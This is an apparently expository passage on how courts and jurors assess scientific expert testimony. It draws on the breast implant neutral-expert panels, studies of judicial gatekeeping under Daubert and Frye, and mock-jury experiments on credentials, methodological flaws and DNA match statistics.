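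English courts formally adopted concurrent evidence in 2013. A 2016 review by the Civil Justice Council, which advises the government, found broad support among judges and lawyers who had used it, but their approval does not show that it made decisions more accurate. Concurrent evidence also does not change how experts are chosen, so a judge could still hear one of the 95 specialists debate one of the five, although the dissenter would have to defend his view directly to a colleague.

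### Judge Jones's advisers in Oregon

The best-documented US experiments with neutral experts came from lawsuits over silicone gel breast implants. Many women claimed that the silicone had caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus. By October 1999 the federal courts had sent more than 27,000 of these cases to one judge, Sam Pointer in Alabama, for pretrial work. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) followed the panel of neutral experts Pointer appointed for two years and compared it with one in Oregon. The study was done for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

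In January 1996 Pointer returned about 70 cases to Oregon. The defendants asked Judge Robert Jones to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on disease, and he decided to appoint technical advisers. He asked his first cousin, Richard Jones, a prominent biochemist, to find them. Richard Jones began with about 75 names. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants did not cause connective tissue disease. Richard Jones eventually found an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a biochemist.

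At a four-day hearing, the parties' experts explained their views and took questions from opposing lawyers, the judge and the advisers. Judge Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. He then asked the advisers whether the plaintiffs' experts had used reliable data and whether their data and methods supported their conclusions. Some advisers found the second question confusing because lawyers were also telling them to judge only the methods, and they saw no clear line between methods and conclusions. The Supreme Court made much the same point in *Joiner* the following year.

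The advisers wrote their reports without seeing each other's. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, the epidemiologist, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned as people in their field do. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, partly because none of the 16 studies they relied on showed enough extra risk to prove causation under Oregon law. If the advisers had written a joint report, he might never have learned that one of them disagreed.

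The advisers took about four months and cost the parties about $76,000. Jones put his ruling on hold until Pointer's panel reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling.

### Judge Pointer's national panel

A defendant had suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer thought that it would be expensive and that the science was changing too fast. Two years later the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one, because they feared that local panels like Oregon's would end their cases before any jury heard them. This time the defendants objected, and Pointer wrote that he could not tell whether they were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit", the folktale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the briar patch when that is what he wants. He granted the plaintiffs' request in May 1996 under Rule 706.

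A selection panel of a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist and three doctors contacted hundreds of scientists, looking for active researchers who had not studied implants, testified about them or taken a public position on them. Telephone interviews did not always reveal conflicts of interest. One candidate said he had none, then declined to sign the form and revealed that he had been paid a five-figure sum to testify for a defendant six months earlier. The four scientists who eventually served had all said no at first. They were the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell.

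Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases, including atypical forms, or disorders of the immune system. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could disagree with the panel in a way their colleagues would consider legitimate. A jury that heard the answer would learn something about the field as well as the panel's own view. He did not ask about local problems such as pain or disfigurement.

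The panel heard from the parties' experts in Alabama and then ran its own meeting with scientists in Washington. The parties sent more than 2,000 documents, which filled over 35 feet of shelves, and at Pointer's urging they listed the articles they considered most important. Panel members also searched the literature themselves but rarely found anything that the parties had not sent. This supports the third view, since the opposing sides had between them found nearly all the evidence, though the court still needed the panel to weigh it.

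In November 1998 all four scientists reported that they had found no reliable basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases. Hulka found no association between implants and any connective tissue disease. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal data showed no effect on the incidence or severity of autoimmune disease. Diamond criticized the design of many studies and found no sign that silicone had caused a general abnormality in women's immune cells. Tugwell noted that many of the women's complaints were common in the general population and found no pattern that distinguished women with implants. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee published a conclusion consistent with theirs.

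Lawyers took the scientists' depositions in February 1999. In April the lawyers questioned them again on video for eight days, so that trial courts around the country could play the testimony to juries. One panelist had imagined the tapes "sitting on a shelf", and technicians were still editing them in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled.

The panel influenced the litigation mainly through settlements. Pointer thought its report had considerably affected negotiations, and claims of disease throughout the body lost much of their value. Hooper and colleagues caution that the panel's effect is hard to isolate, because cases had been settling at about the same rate all along. The episode shows that a court can get a careful answer from neutral scientists, but it provides little evidence of how jurors would use that answer.

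### Expense and delay

The scientists' work, including their selection and depositions, cost about $940,000. Their lawyers cost at least another $1.16 million, and editing the tapes had cost $165,000 by December 2000. The total comes to about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. The Oregon advisers cost much less in total but nearly $1,100 per case. A New York lawyer quoted in Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims Part 22* (1997) called a panel a great approach for tens of thousands of cases that share the same scientific evidence.

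Few disputes are that large, and Hooper and colleagues recommend panels only for extraordinary cases. Judges rarely appoint even one expert. Joe Cecil, one of Hooper's co-authors, recalled in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* that researchers in 1990 found more articles calling for such appointments than actual appointments. Neutral advice need not be expensive, though, because a single joint expert can cost less than the two experts the parties would otherwise hire.

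Pointer's process took about three years, but most of the panelists thought firmer deadlines could have cut it to one. Nobody chaired the panel, so its members had to decide how to divide the work and combine four chapters into a report. Their lawyer wanted them to talk only on a special telephone line with an attorney listening, but they soon gave this up. A court that learned from these mistakes could avoid some of the delay, but it would still have to find the scientists.

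### Finding someone without a stake

People who know a disputed question well have often taken a position on it. Pointer's selection panel excluded anyone who had done research on implants, so the scientists who served had to learn that literature from the beginning. The panel also considered the American College of Rheumatology unsuitable to nominate candidates, because the College had announced in 1995 that studies showed no demonstrable added risk of connective tissue disease from implants. If most specialists have publicly taken a position, a court that appoints only the undecided will leave out the majority, which can distort its picture of the field.

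This precaution probably made the result more convincing in the implant cases. Four scientists who had not already taken a position examined the evidence and reached much the same conclusion as the College. On Goldman's account, their agreement counts for more than that of four people who had already endorsed the College's statement.

During the depositions, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one panelist had solicited money from defendants for a conference unrelated to implants. The panelist had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another, and had received $750 for attending a half-day event. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the panelist and withdraw the whole report. He refused because he found the work unbiased and had deliberately allowed contact with the companies on other subjects, but he let the plaintiffs' lawyers question the panelist about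 the money at length on tape.

Pointer also thought that excluding everyone with industry ties would rule out many of the best-qualified academics. This is a good practical reason to tolerate such ties, but it does not address the plaintiffs' larger complaint that industry money had subtly biased researchers in general. Goldman's warning about biases shared by a whole discipline applies to an expert chosen by the court as much as to one chosen by a party.

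Experts can also favor one side for reasons other than money. An opinion in *Scott v. Spanjer Bros*, a 1962 federal appeal, warns that a judge unaware that a field has opposing schools of thought may appoint a committed member of one. In *Saunders*, a neurologist might have given the spinal taps more weight than a psychiatrist would, so the judge's choice of specialty could have strongly influenced the outcome. A panel drawn from several disciplines reduces this danger, although lawyers for the implant plaintiffs complained that the panel in their case lacked a pathologist and a polymer chemist.

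### What the parties lose

Trial lawyers have an obvious reason to dislike neutral experts. Charles quotes one of them, Melvin Belli, as saying that he would think he was wasting his money if he got himself an impartial witness. But lawyers who lose control of the experts may lose the chance to correct a mistake. In Oregon, lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers and knew little about them. Jones had not planned to let anyone question the advisers. After the plaintiffs objected, he agreed to communicate with the advisers on the record and held a hearing at which lawyers could ask about the scientific basis of their reports.

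Rule 706 provides for questioning from the start, and parties who dislike the court's expert can call their own. These protections have a drawback, because scientists are not used to them. Some of Pointer's panelists were indignant when lawyers asked for their private notes, and one thought the report should be judged on its scientific merit, without any depositions. Pointer saw a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who mostly judge a study by what it reports, and lawyers, who also look for motives that may have influenced the person who did it.

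The wording of the court's question matters too. Pointer told the panel to apply the standard of proof its members used in their own fields. One plaintiffs' lawyer objected that scientists require more certainty than the preponderance standard does. Cheng's consensus rule would have to overcome the same difficulty. The difference in standards may not have changed the answer on implants, since Hulka found no association. It could matter more in the acetaminophen litigation, where scientists disagree about a modest association. Parties can raise such objections early if they see the question before the scientists start work. Pointer showed both sides a draft of his written instructions and adopted many of their suggestions.

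## Can judges tell sound methods from unsound ones?

US judges rarely appoint an expert, so a judge screening testimony under Rule 702 must usually rely on only the parties' papers and her own understanding. Scholars disagree about whether that is enough. The legal scholar Daniel Faigman concedes that most lawyers learned as students that medicine and engineering were not for them, and that judges are drawn from this group, but he still thinks judges are often the right people to decide scientific questions. Koehler (2019) asks how a trial judge can know whether a forensic theory is sound or an error rate is comfortably low, and wants judges to seek guidance from the broader scientific community. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) accepts that federal judges are unusually able, but calls the belief that they reason better than everyone else exaggerated at best. It warns that a judge who doesn't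 notice that she needs technical advice will not appoint an expert.

### What judges understand

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a nationally representative random sample of 400 state court judges. About half worked in states that used *Daubert* and half in *Frye* states. The judges supported the gatekeeping role whichever test their state followed, but many could not explain the ideas it depends on. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, describe the judges' understanding of falsifiability and error rates as strikingly poor.

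A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is wrong. Marston's theory of lying is falsifiable because it would be wrong if liars' blood pressure didn't rise. Chief Justice Rehnquist predicted in *Daubert* that some federal judges would be as puzzled by falsifiability as he was. The survey suggests that many state judges were puzzled by it too.

In *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking a forensic witness for his error rate, meaning how often his method gave the wrong answer. The witness said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against was convicted. But the juries may have convicted those defendants because they believed him, so the convictions don't show that he was right. A judge who doesn't understand error rates might miss this and accept the answer.

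The judges in the survey found general acceptance the most useful of the *Daubert* factors. *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) reports that 32% of them thought the Supreme Court meant *Daubert* to raise the threshold for expert evidence, while 23% thought the Court meant to lower it.

These results are discouraging, but explaining a term over the telephone is different from spotting a flaw in the evidence in a case. A judge who could not define an error rate might still see the problem if she read in the defendant's brief that an examiner had misidentified a third of his practice samples. The answers are also about 25 years old.

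### A planted flaw

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested judges' decisions more directly. Judges read descriptions of an expert's psychological research that varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it and whether the study's design supported its conclusion (internal validity). One version contained a confound, as an experiment on violent films would if one group watched a violent film late at night and the other watched a calm film in the morning.

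Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the expert's evidence, and neither the validity of the research behind it nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference to their decisions. Their rulings showed *general scepticism*, which means discounting strong and weak evidence alike. A good gatekeeper needs *sensitivity*, which means believing strong evidence more than weak evidence.

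The judges' ratings of the research were more encouraging. Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower. This suggests that training helps, although the judges who had it may have been more interested in science to begin with.

The low admission rate makes the experiment harder to interpret. A judge who thinks jurors don't need a psychologist's help will exclude a good study and a bad one alike, even if she can tell them apart. The judges also worked from descriptions of the research, without opposing briefs. In a real case, the other side would probably hire a psychologist to find the confound, and its brief would explain why it mattered. The experiment therefore measures what judges notice unaided better than it measures how they rule after both sides have argued. A fairer test would include opposing briefs, even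 for the valid study, because lawyers criticize good research too.

### What written rulings show

Carol Krafka and colleagues surveyed more than 300 federal judges for a study published in 2002, which Jurs and DeVito summarize. The judges reported that after *Daubert* they examined expert evidence more closely and were less likely to admit it. However, only 18% of the exclusions they reported were for unreliability.

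RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2002) summarizes a study in which Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill analyzed 399 opinions that federal trial judges wrote between 1980 and 1999. After adjusting for the type of case, the field of the evidence and the appeals circuit, they found that judges excluded 53% of the expert evidence in the two years before *Daubert* and 70% between mid-1996 and mid-1997.

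Judges also found evidence unreliable more and more often until mid-1997, then less often over the next two years. Dixon and Gill think the decline probably came about because parties had begun to tailor their evidence to the new standard. If so, gatekeeping was working, because lawyers had stopped offering some of the testimony that judges would have excluded. But judges would also have found evidence unreliable less often if they had become less strict.

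Judges became more demanding about relevance and qualifications as well as reliability. They began to find some evidence unreliable even though the expert's field accepted it, and a lack of general acceptance remained as much of an obstacle as before. They also mentioned more often how clearly and coherently experts explained their methods. A lay judge can assess whether an explanation is clear, but experts can also explain unsound methods clearly.

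After *Daubert*, more of these disputes ended in summary judgment, which decides some or all of a case without a trial. Judges granted it in 21% of challenges in the four years before *Daubert*, in 48% between mid-1995 and mid-1997, and in 42% over the next two years. The rate was 37% for most of the 1980s, so the increase is smaller when measured from then.

Published opinions are a selected sample, which can distort such counts. Suppose judges rule on 1,000 experts and exclude 300 of them. They write opinions on 60% of the exclusions, which may end a case and so need explaining, but on only 20% of the admissions. A researcher who searches a database of these opinions will find 180 exclusions and 140 admissions, an exclusion rate of 56%, when the true rate is 30%. If judges then start writing opinions on only 10% of the admissions, the rate in the database will rise to 72%, even though their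 rulings have not changed.

Cheng and Yoon add that most lawsuits settle, many before any judge would write an opinion. In 1991 and 1992, only 2.9% of tort cases in state courts went to trial. Opinions are also polished and may leave out what influenced the judge. Appeals are an even narrower sample, because a party has to lose and then decide that an appeal is worthwhile.

In criminal appeals, by contrast, Groscup and colleagues (2002) found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts after *Daubert*. Their paper, *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, examined 693 state and federal decisions from 1988 to 1999. After *Daubert*, courts discussed reliability at greater length but said little about testing, peer review or error rates.

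### Does the choice of test matter?

Cheng and Yoon avoided the problem of published opinions by looking at whether defendants moved their cases from state to federal court. When the two sides come from different states and enough money is at stake, a defendant sued in state court has 30 days to make this move, which is called removal. The state's tort law still applies in federal court, but federal courts have used *Daubert* since 1993. A defendant in a *Frye* state who thinks *Daubert* is stricter therefore has a reason to remove the case, and loses that reason if the state adopts *Daubert* too.

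Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in 1997, while nearby New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut with Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island. Between 1994–1996 and 1998–2000, the share of tort cases that defendants removed to federal court went from 0.31% to 0.30% in Connecticut and from 0.57% to 0.70% in the New York counties. Connecticut's rate fell relative to New York's, as it should have if defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter. But the relative change was not statistically significant, and the study had only one rate per region per year.

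Cheng and Yoon then studied 16 states from 1994 to 2000. They allowed for each state's usual removal rate and for yearly changes that affected all the states. A state's use of *Daubert* lowered its removal rate by an estimated 0.005 percentage points, which is practically nothing. They suggested that *Daubert* had made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, so it no longer mattered much which test a state formally used.

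The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.18 percentage points to a rise of 0.17, and the removal rate under *Frye* averaged about 0.78%, so the data are consistent with the rate rising or falling by about a fifth. The sample also included car accidents and other cases where the test for scientific evidence might not have mattered much. Cheng and Yoon could not study product liability separately, because courts had recorded such cases too inconsistently.

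Jurs and DeVito used the same databases as Cheng and Yoon and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that in 13 states that used *Frye*, removals to federal court rose from 0.45% to 0.53% of state tort cases after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*. In five states that later adopted *Daubert* themselves, removed cases fell from about 30% to 25% of the tort cases in federal court. Jurs and DeVito concluded that defense lawyers regard *Daubert* as stricter, and they accused Cheng and Yoon of miscalculating removal rates.

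Their evidence is mixed too. Removals in the five states did not fall significantly when measured against cases filed in state court. Their first comparison has no control group, because every federal court switched to *Daubert* at the same time, so any other national change after 1993 could have caused the increase. They also treated nearly four million lawsuits as separate observations, though only a few states had changed their law, and this can make a small difference look very certain. Defense lawyers may well have a mild preference for *Daubert*. But even a clear result would only show what lawyers expected judges to do, and judges could be stricter without being any better at recognizing bad science.

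### Civil plaintiffs and prosecutors

The rules for admitting experts are largely the same in civil and criminal cases, but the results differ. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants virtually always lost their challenges to the government's. Déirdre Dwyer described the same pattern in *(Why) Are Civil and Criminal Expert Evidence Different?*, written about fifteen years after *Daubert*. She thought that if courts treated the two kinds of case differently at all, they should perhaps demand more of prosecutors, but they seemed to be doing the opposite.

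The difference could arise because civil and criminal cases involve different types of expert, so a comparison within one field is more informative. Justice Speakers Institute, which trains judges, describes a study of federal rulings on handwriting experts. Judges admitted them in 91% of criminal cases when the prosecution offered them, but refused them 64% of the time when civil plaintiffs offered them. The experts may have differed in skill or in how much they claimed, but handwriting comparison is unlikely to be so much more reliable in criminal cases.

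Counts of appeals are weaker evidence, because appeals courts can overturn only a manifestly wrong ruling and so can be expected to uphold most trial judges' decisions. The blog post *Daubert and Criminal Justice* (2012) quotes an article's figures for federal criminal appeals in the first seven years after *Daubert*. The government won 61 of the 67 appeals in which defendants challenged its experts, and defendants lost 44 of the 54 appeals over the exclusion of their own. In both groups, the government's wins were cases in which the appeals court upheld the trial judge.

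Differences in how often lawyers challenge experts are also hard to interpret. The economist Edoardo Peruzzi found that plaintiffs' experts in antitrust cases were more likely to face a *Daubert* challenge than defendants' experts. But defendants have more to gain from these challenges even if judges are impartial. Excluding a plaintiff's only expert may end the case, whereas a defendant who loses an expert can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved the claim.

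Money probably matters as well, since a judge may miss a flaw in a fingerprint examiner's work if the defendant cannot pay someone to point it out. Judges may also be reluctant to exclude types of evidence that courts have accepted for decades. The 2009 and 2016 reports on forensic science found that some of this evidence, such as bite-mark comparison, had little scientific support, so at least part of the leniency toward prosecutors was a mistake. This does not show that judges were right to be strict with civil plaintiffs.

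### Strictness and accuracy

A judge who excludes more experts is a better gatekeeper only if she excludes the right ones. The table covers 100 hypothetical experts who come before a court, 50 with sound opinions and 50 with unsound ones. The exclusion rates are those Dixon and Gill found, but the other numbers are invented.

| | Unsound opinions excluded | Sound opinions excluded | Exclusion rate | Wrong rulings |
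|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 36 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 53% | 31 |
| After, if judges improve | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 70% | 24 |
| After, if judges get worse | 38 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 70% | 44 |

A researcher who counts exclusions sees the same increase, from 53% to 70%, in both versions of the later period. RAND acknowledges that its data could not show how accurately judges were screening evidence. More recent counts have the same limitation. LawSnap's *Do Judges Trust Some Experts More* examined 935 challenges in 550 federal rulings to compare how often courts exclude or limit experts from different disciplines. If judges exclude economists more often than doctors, it could be because economists give worse testimony or because judges find doctors easier to trust.

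The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Wrongly excluding expert evidence can leave an injured person with no case, while wrongly admitting it lets the jury hear bad evidence, which may seem more convincing because it is presented in court. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, people were less critical of expert evidence presented as part of a trial than of the same evidence presented elsewhere. Telling them that a judge had reviewed the evidence made no difference. The researchers inferred that people assume judges always review expert evidence, although other features of a trial might also make evidence seem more trustworthy.

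To find out whether judges are accurate, researchers would need to compare their rulings with an independent assessment of the science. They could start with complete court files, including rulings without published opinions. Scientists could then grade each expert's methods by the standards of the time, without knowing which side hired the expert or how the judge ruled. This would show how often judges excluded sound work and how often they admitted unsound work.

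Researchers could also check the experts' conclusions against later findings. If judges screen well, the opinions they admit should turn out right more often than those they exclude. Researchers can already make this check for some well-known cases. Courts admitted testimony based on supposed signs of arson that proved unreliable when researchers tested them, while Judge Jones's exclusion of the breast implant experts fits what two scientific panels later concluded. But these cases are well known partly because of how they turned out, so we can't use them to estimate how often judges are right.

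Later findings would be most useful for checking judges' rulings on general causation and forensic techniques, which scientists can keep testing. They would be less useful for checking rulings on what made one person ill, because decisive evidence may never appear. Even on general causation they would be an imperfect measure, because a judge can be right under Rule 702 to admit an opinion that later proves wrong.

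## What jurors do with technical testimony

When a judge wrongly admits an unsound opinion, jurors may still recognize its flaws. Researchers have two main accounts of how jurors evaluate technical testimony. According to one, jurors follow the expert's reasoning as far as they can, compare it with the other evidence and notice when something is missing. According to the other, they do this only when the content is easy to understand, and rely on the expert's credentials and manner when it is hard.

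The idea that jurors fall back on credentials comes from research on persuasion. People tend to examine an argument when they are willing and able to follow it, which psychologists call *central* processing. Otherwise, they tend to rely on *peripheral* information, such as the speaker's reputation. Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, so when they rely on credentials, it is more likely because they can't follow the testimony. This can be reasonable, since credentials are one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, but a juror can't learn from a scientist's degrees that the scientist's study had no control group.

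Jurors often have to choose between experts. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials. Experts testified in 86% of them, with an average of nearly four experts per trial. In 57% of the trials, the opposing experts came from the same general field.

### Jargon and credentials

Cooper and colleagues made a one-hour video of a fictitious trial, adapted from real lawsuits, in which a worker claimed that PCBs, the chemicals in *Joiner*, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist testified for the company. The biochemist had either degrees from famous universities, 45 articles and the editorship of a journal, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. He also either said plainly that PCBs had caused liver disease in animals or used jargon such as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis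 and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and jargon versions conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used jargon.

Fifty-four people from the Princeton area each watched one version, gave a verdict, and estimated how likely it was that PCBs had caused the cancer.

| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Voted for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
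|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Impressive credentials nearly doubled the estimate when the biochemist used jargon. When he spoke plainly, modest credentials did somewhat better, but that difference could have been due to chance. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors rely on credentials when they cannot easily follow the testimony.

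The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Given the group sizes, 91% and 64% correspond to 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues reported that the difference was highly significant (p = 0.001). But the test they used, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on those counts, even when testing only for a difference in the predicted direction. The estimates of causation are better evidence for their conclusion.

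There is also little sign that the jargon stopped people from understanding. Participants answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions correctly on average, and those who heard jargon did about as well as the others. The quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Participants heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate, so nobody could explain the jargon to them.

In experiments published in 2016, Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks and colleagues varied a forensic examiner's background and experience, whether anyone had scientifically tested the method, and how sophisticated the technology was. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* reports that mock jurors found the same match more persuasive when it came from a highly experienced examiner with an impressive background. Scientific testing of the method made some difference in the online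 experiments but none in a more realistic simulation in which participants deliberated. The sophistication of the technology had no effect.

This result is more troubling than Cooper's, because the mock jurors preferred the weaker evidence. An examiner can work for years without learning which matches were wrong, whereas a test with known answers would show how often the method fails.

Credentials mattered less in more recent experiments. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three online experiments with 1,853 mock jurors, who read about a murder trial in which an expert matched DNA from the victim's car door handle to the defendant. The jurors thought an expert with a doctorate knew slightly more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the doctorate had no reliable effect on their verdicts. Their satisfaction with the expert's explanation was a better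 predictor. In the first experiment, each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with nearly double the odds of a guilty vote.

People who already think a defendant is guilty may find the prosecution's expert more satisfying, so that correlation doesn't show that better explanations win verdicts. In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues therefore varied how clearly and confidently the expert spoke while keeping the method and conclusion the same. Participants thought the clearer expert knew more, and those who thought the expert knew more were more likely to convict. But the clearer explanation did not significantly change verdicts overall.

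Jurors' satisfaction fits neither account neatly. A juror who distrusts a muddled explanation is paying attention to the testimony, but an expert can explain a bad method clearly and confidently. Gittings and colleagues did not vary whether the DNA work was sound, so their experiments cannot show whether good science satisfies jurors more than bad science.

### What real jurors talk about

In *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans (2003) analyzed interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials. The jurors said they had considered the experts' credentials and motives, but also whether the testimony was complete and consistent. This supports the view that jurors weigh content, but it relies on the jurors' own accounts, and a juror persuaded by an expert's manner may sincerely remember being persuaded by the argument.

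Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar, Mary Rose and colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona. They found that jurors spent considerable effort on the substance of expert testimony and compared it with the other evidence. Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses, and some jurors asked experts about their methods and reasoning. The films are the best evidence that real jurors do not simply pick the expert with the longer résumé. But jurors can discuss a study at length and still misread it, and the researchers could not tell from the films which expert was right.

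Mock trials make it easier to check what jurors have understood. For *Science in the jury box* (2011), Hans, Kaye and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped trial with expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA from their mothers, so maternal relatives normally share it, and unrelated people sometimes do too. A match therefore identifies a person much less precisely than a match of ordinary DNA. The jurors understood the testimony moderately well, although some misunderstood definitions or drew wrong inferences. Those with more education did better.

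Educated jurors may be scarce where they are most needed. Cooper and colleagues cite research which found that jurors in long civil trials were less likely than those in short ones to have been to college or to know anything about the subject. Courts excuse busy professionals from long trials, and lawyers can remove potential jurors who know the field.

Understanding an expert is only part of a juror's task. Hans and Saks list two further difficulties, resolving conflicts between experts and applying the science to the rest of the case. A juror could answer every question about Baccarelli's testimony on the sibling studies and still not know whether to believe him.

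### Flaws that nobody points out

In 2009, Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez tested whether jurors can spot bad research by themselves. They gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written summary of a civil case in which an expert testified about a psychological study. The study was sound in one version, while in the others it lacked a control group, contained a confound, or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results.

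An expert might cite a study to support the claim that leading questions distort children's memories. If every child in the study got leading questions, the study has no control group, and the children's mistakes might reflect ordinary forgetting. If the children who got leading questions also waited a month longer before the interview, the delay is a confound. If the interviewer knew which children were supposed to make mistakes, he might have unintentionally encouraged those mistakes.

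The participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the studies with the other two flaws. A missing comparison may be easier to notice because a juror only has to ask, "Compared with what?" To notice a confound, the juror has to think of another explanation for a difference the expert has already explained. The participants had no help from a cross-examiner, so the results show what jurors miss on their own.

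Laypeople recognize at least one simple sign of a study's quality, its sample size. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that favored the defense. In one case, police had questioned a drug suspect's 16-year-old son, and the defense lawyer cited research on how suggestive questions distort young people's memories. The studies had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In one experiment, laypeople's average confidence in the findings was 68 out of 100 for the large studies and 53 for the small ones.

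They were worse at recognizing other signs. People with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses, which combine many studies, more than single studies. Laypeople did not, even though the researchers had explained the terms and made them pass a comprehension check. Neither group put more trust in studies with plans registered in advance.

None of these features affected how guilty people thought the suspect was, even among doctorate holders. Wiechert and colleagues infer that recognizing good research may not be enough to change a decision. The participants had some excuse, because a study can show that suggestive questions often mislead teenagers without showing that they misled this one. Still, if a study of 1,000 people makes the son's statement look less trustworthy than a study of 10 does, it should also make the father look at least slightly less guilty.

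### A match that might be a mistake

Forensic evidence often comes with a number, and the most impressive number may not be the one that matters. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an unrelated person's DNA would match a sample from a crime scene. Suppose also that the laboratory sometimes mixes up samples, so that it reports a match for one in every 1,000 people whose DNA does not match. As with Goldman's experts, the value of the report depends on a ratio:

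P(reported match, if the suspect is the source) ÷ P(reported match, if the suspect is not the source)

If the laboratory never misses a true match, it will report a match with probability 1 when the suspect is the source. When the suspect is not the source, it may report a match because of a coincidence, with probability 0.000001, or by mistake, with probability 0.999999 × 0.001. These add up to about 0.001001, and 1 ÷ 0.001001 is about 999. The report is therefore about 1,000 times as likely if the suspect is the source as if he is not. Ignoring laboratory error would give a figure of a million.

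If the chance of a coincidental match fell to one in a billion, the ratio would rise only from 999 to 1,000. Halving the laboratory's error rate instead would raise it to nearly 2,000.

Allowing for laboratory error can decide a criminal case, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose the other evidence leaves 1,000 people, including the defendant, who are equally likely to be the source, so the odds that he is the source are 1 to 999. A juror who multiplies those odds by a million will think he is 99.9% likely to be the source, but one who allows for the laboratory's mistakes will multiply them by 999 and think the chance is 50%.

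In *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) compared the weight people gave to DNA evidence with the weight that probability theory recommends. They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with members of a county jury pool. On average, participants came fairly close, but they only partly corrected for the chance of a false match and gave the evidence too much weight when that chance was relatively high. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. If half the participants gave a match far too much weight and half gave it far too little, the average might look fine, but a defendant could still draw a jury made up mostly of people who give it too much.

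Several earlier experiments, including one by Faigman and A. J. Baglioni (1988), found that people gave scientific evidence too little weight. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports something similar from the mitochondrial DNA trial. The prosecution's expert testified that the DNA ruled out 99.98% of people. About one person in 5,000 would therefore match, or about 100 people in a city of 500,000.

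Some jurors made well-known mistakes with such figures. One is to think a matching defendant has only a 0.02% chance of being innocent, which ignores the other 99 people who match. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because 100 people share it, even though it rules out the other 499,900. Kaye and colleagues found that errors favoring the defense were more common than errors favoring the prosecution. Their results give little support to the fear that a large number will overwhelm a jury.

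In two experiments, people gave very different weight to the same fingerprint evidence depending on how the examiner presented it. How he addressed possible mistakes made more difference than the words he used to describe the match.

### Cross-examination

A cross-examiner can point out a confound or error rate that jurors would otherwise miss. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether this helps. They played 32 six-student juries a recorded trial based on Cooper's PCB case. One expert relied on a published rat study with a control group and a realistic way of giving the rats PCBs. The other relied on an unpublished study with no control group and a less realistic method. The worker's expert had the stronger study for some juries, and the company's expert had it for the rest.

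Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, a lawyer also pointed out the flaws in the weaker study. The researchers combined each student juror's verdict and level of confidence into a score on a 22-point scale, where a high score meant confidence in the verdict that the stronger study supported. Students who heard about the flaws scored about one point higher on average than the others, both before and after deliberation.

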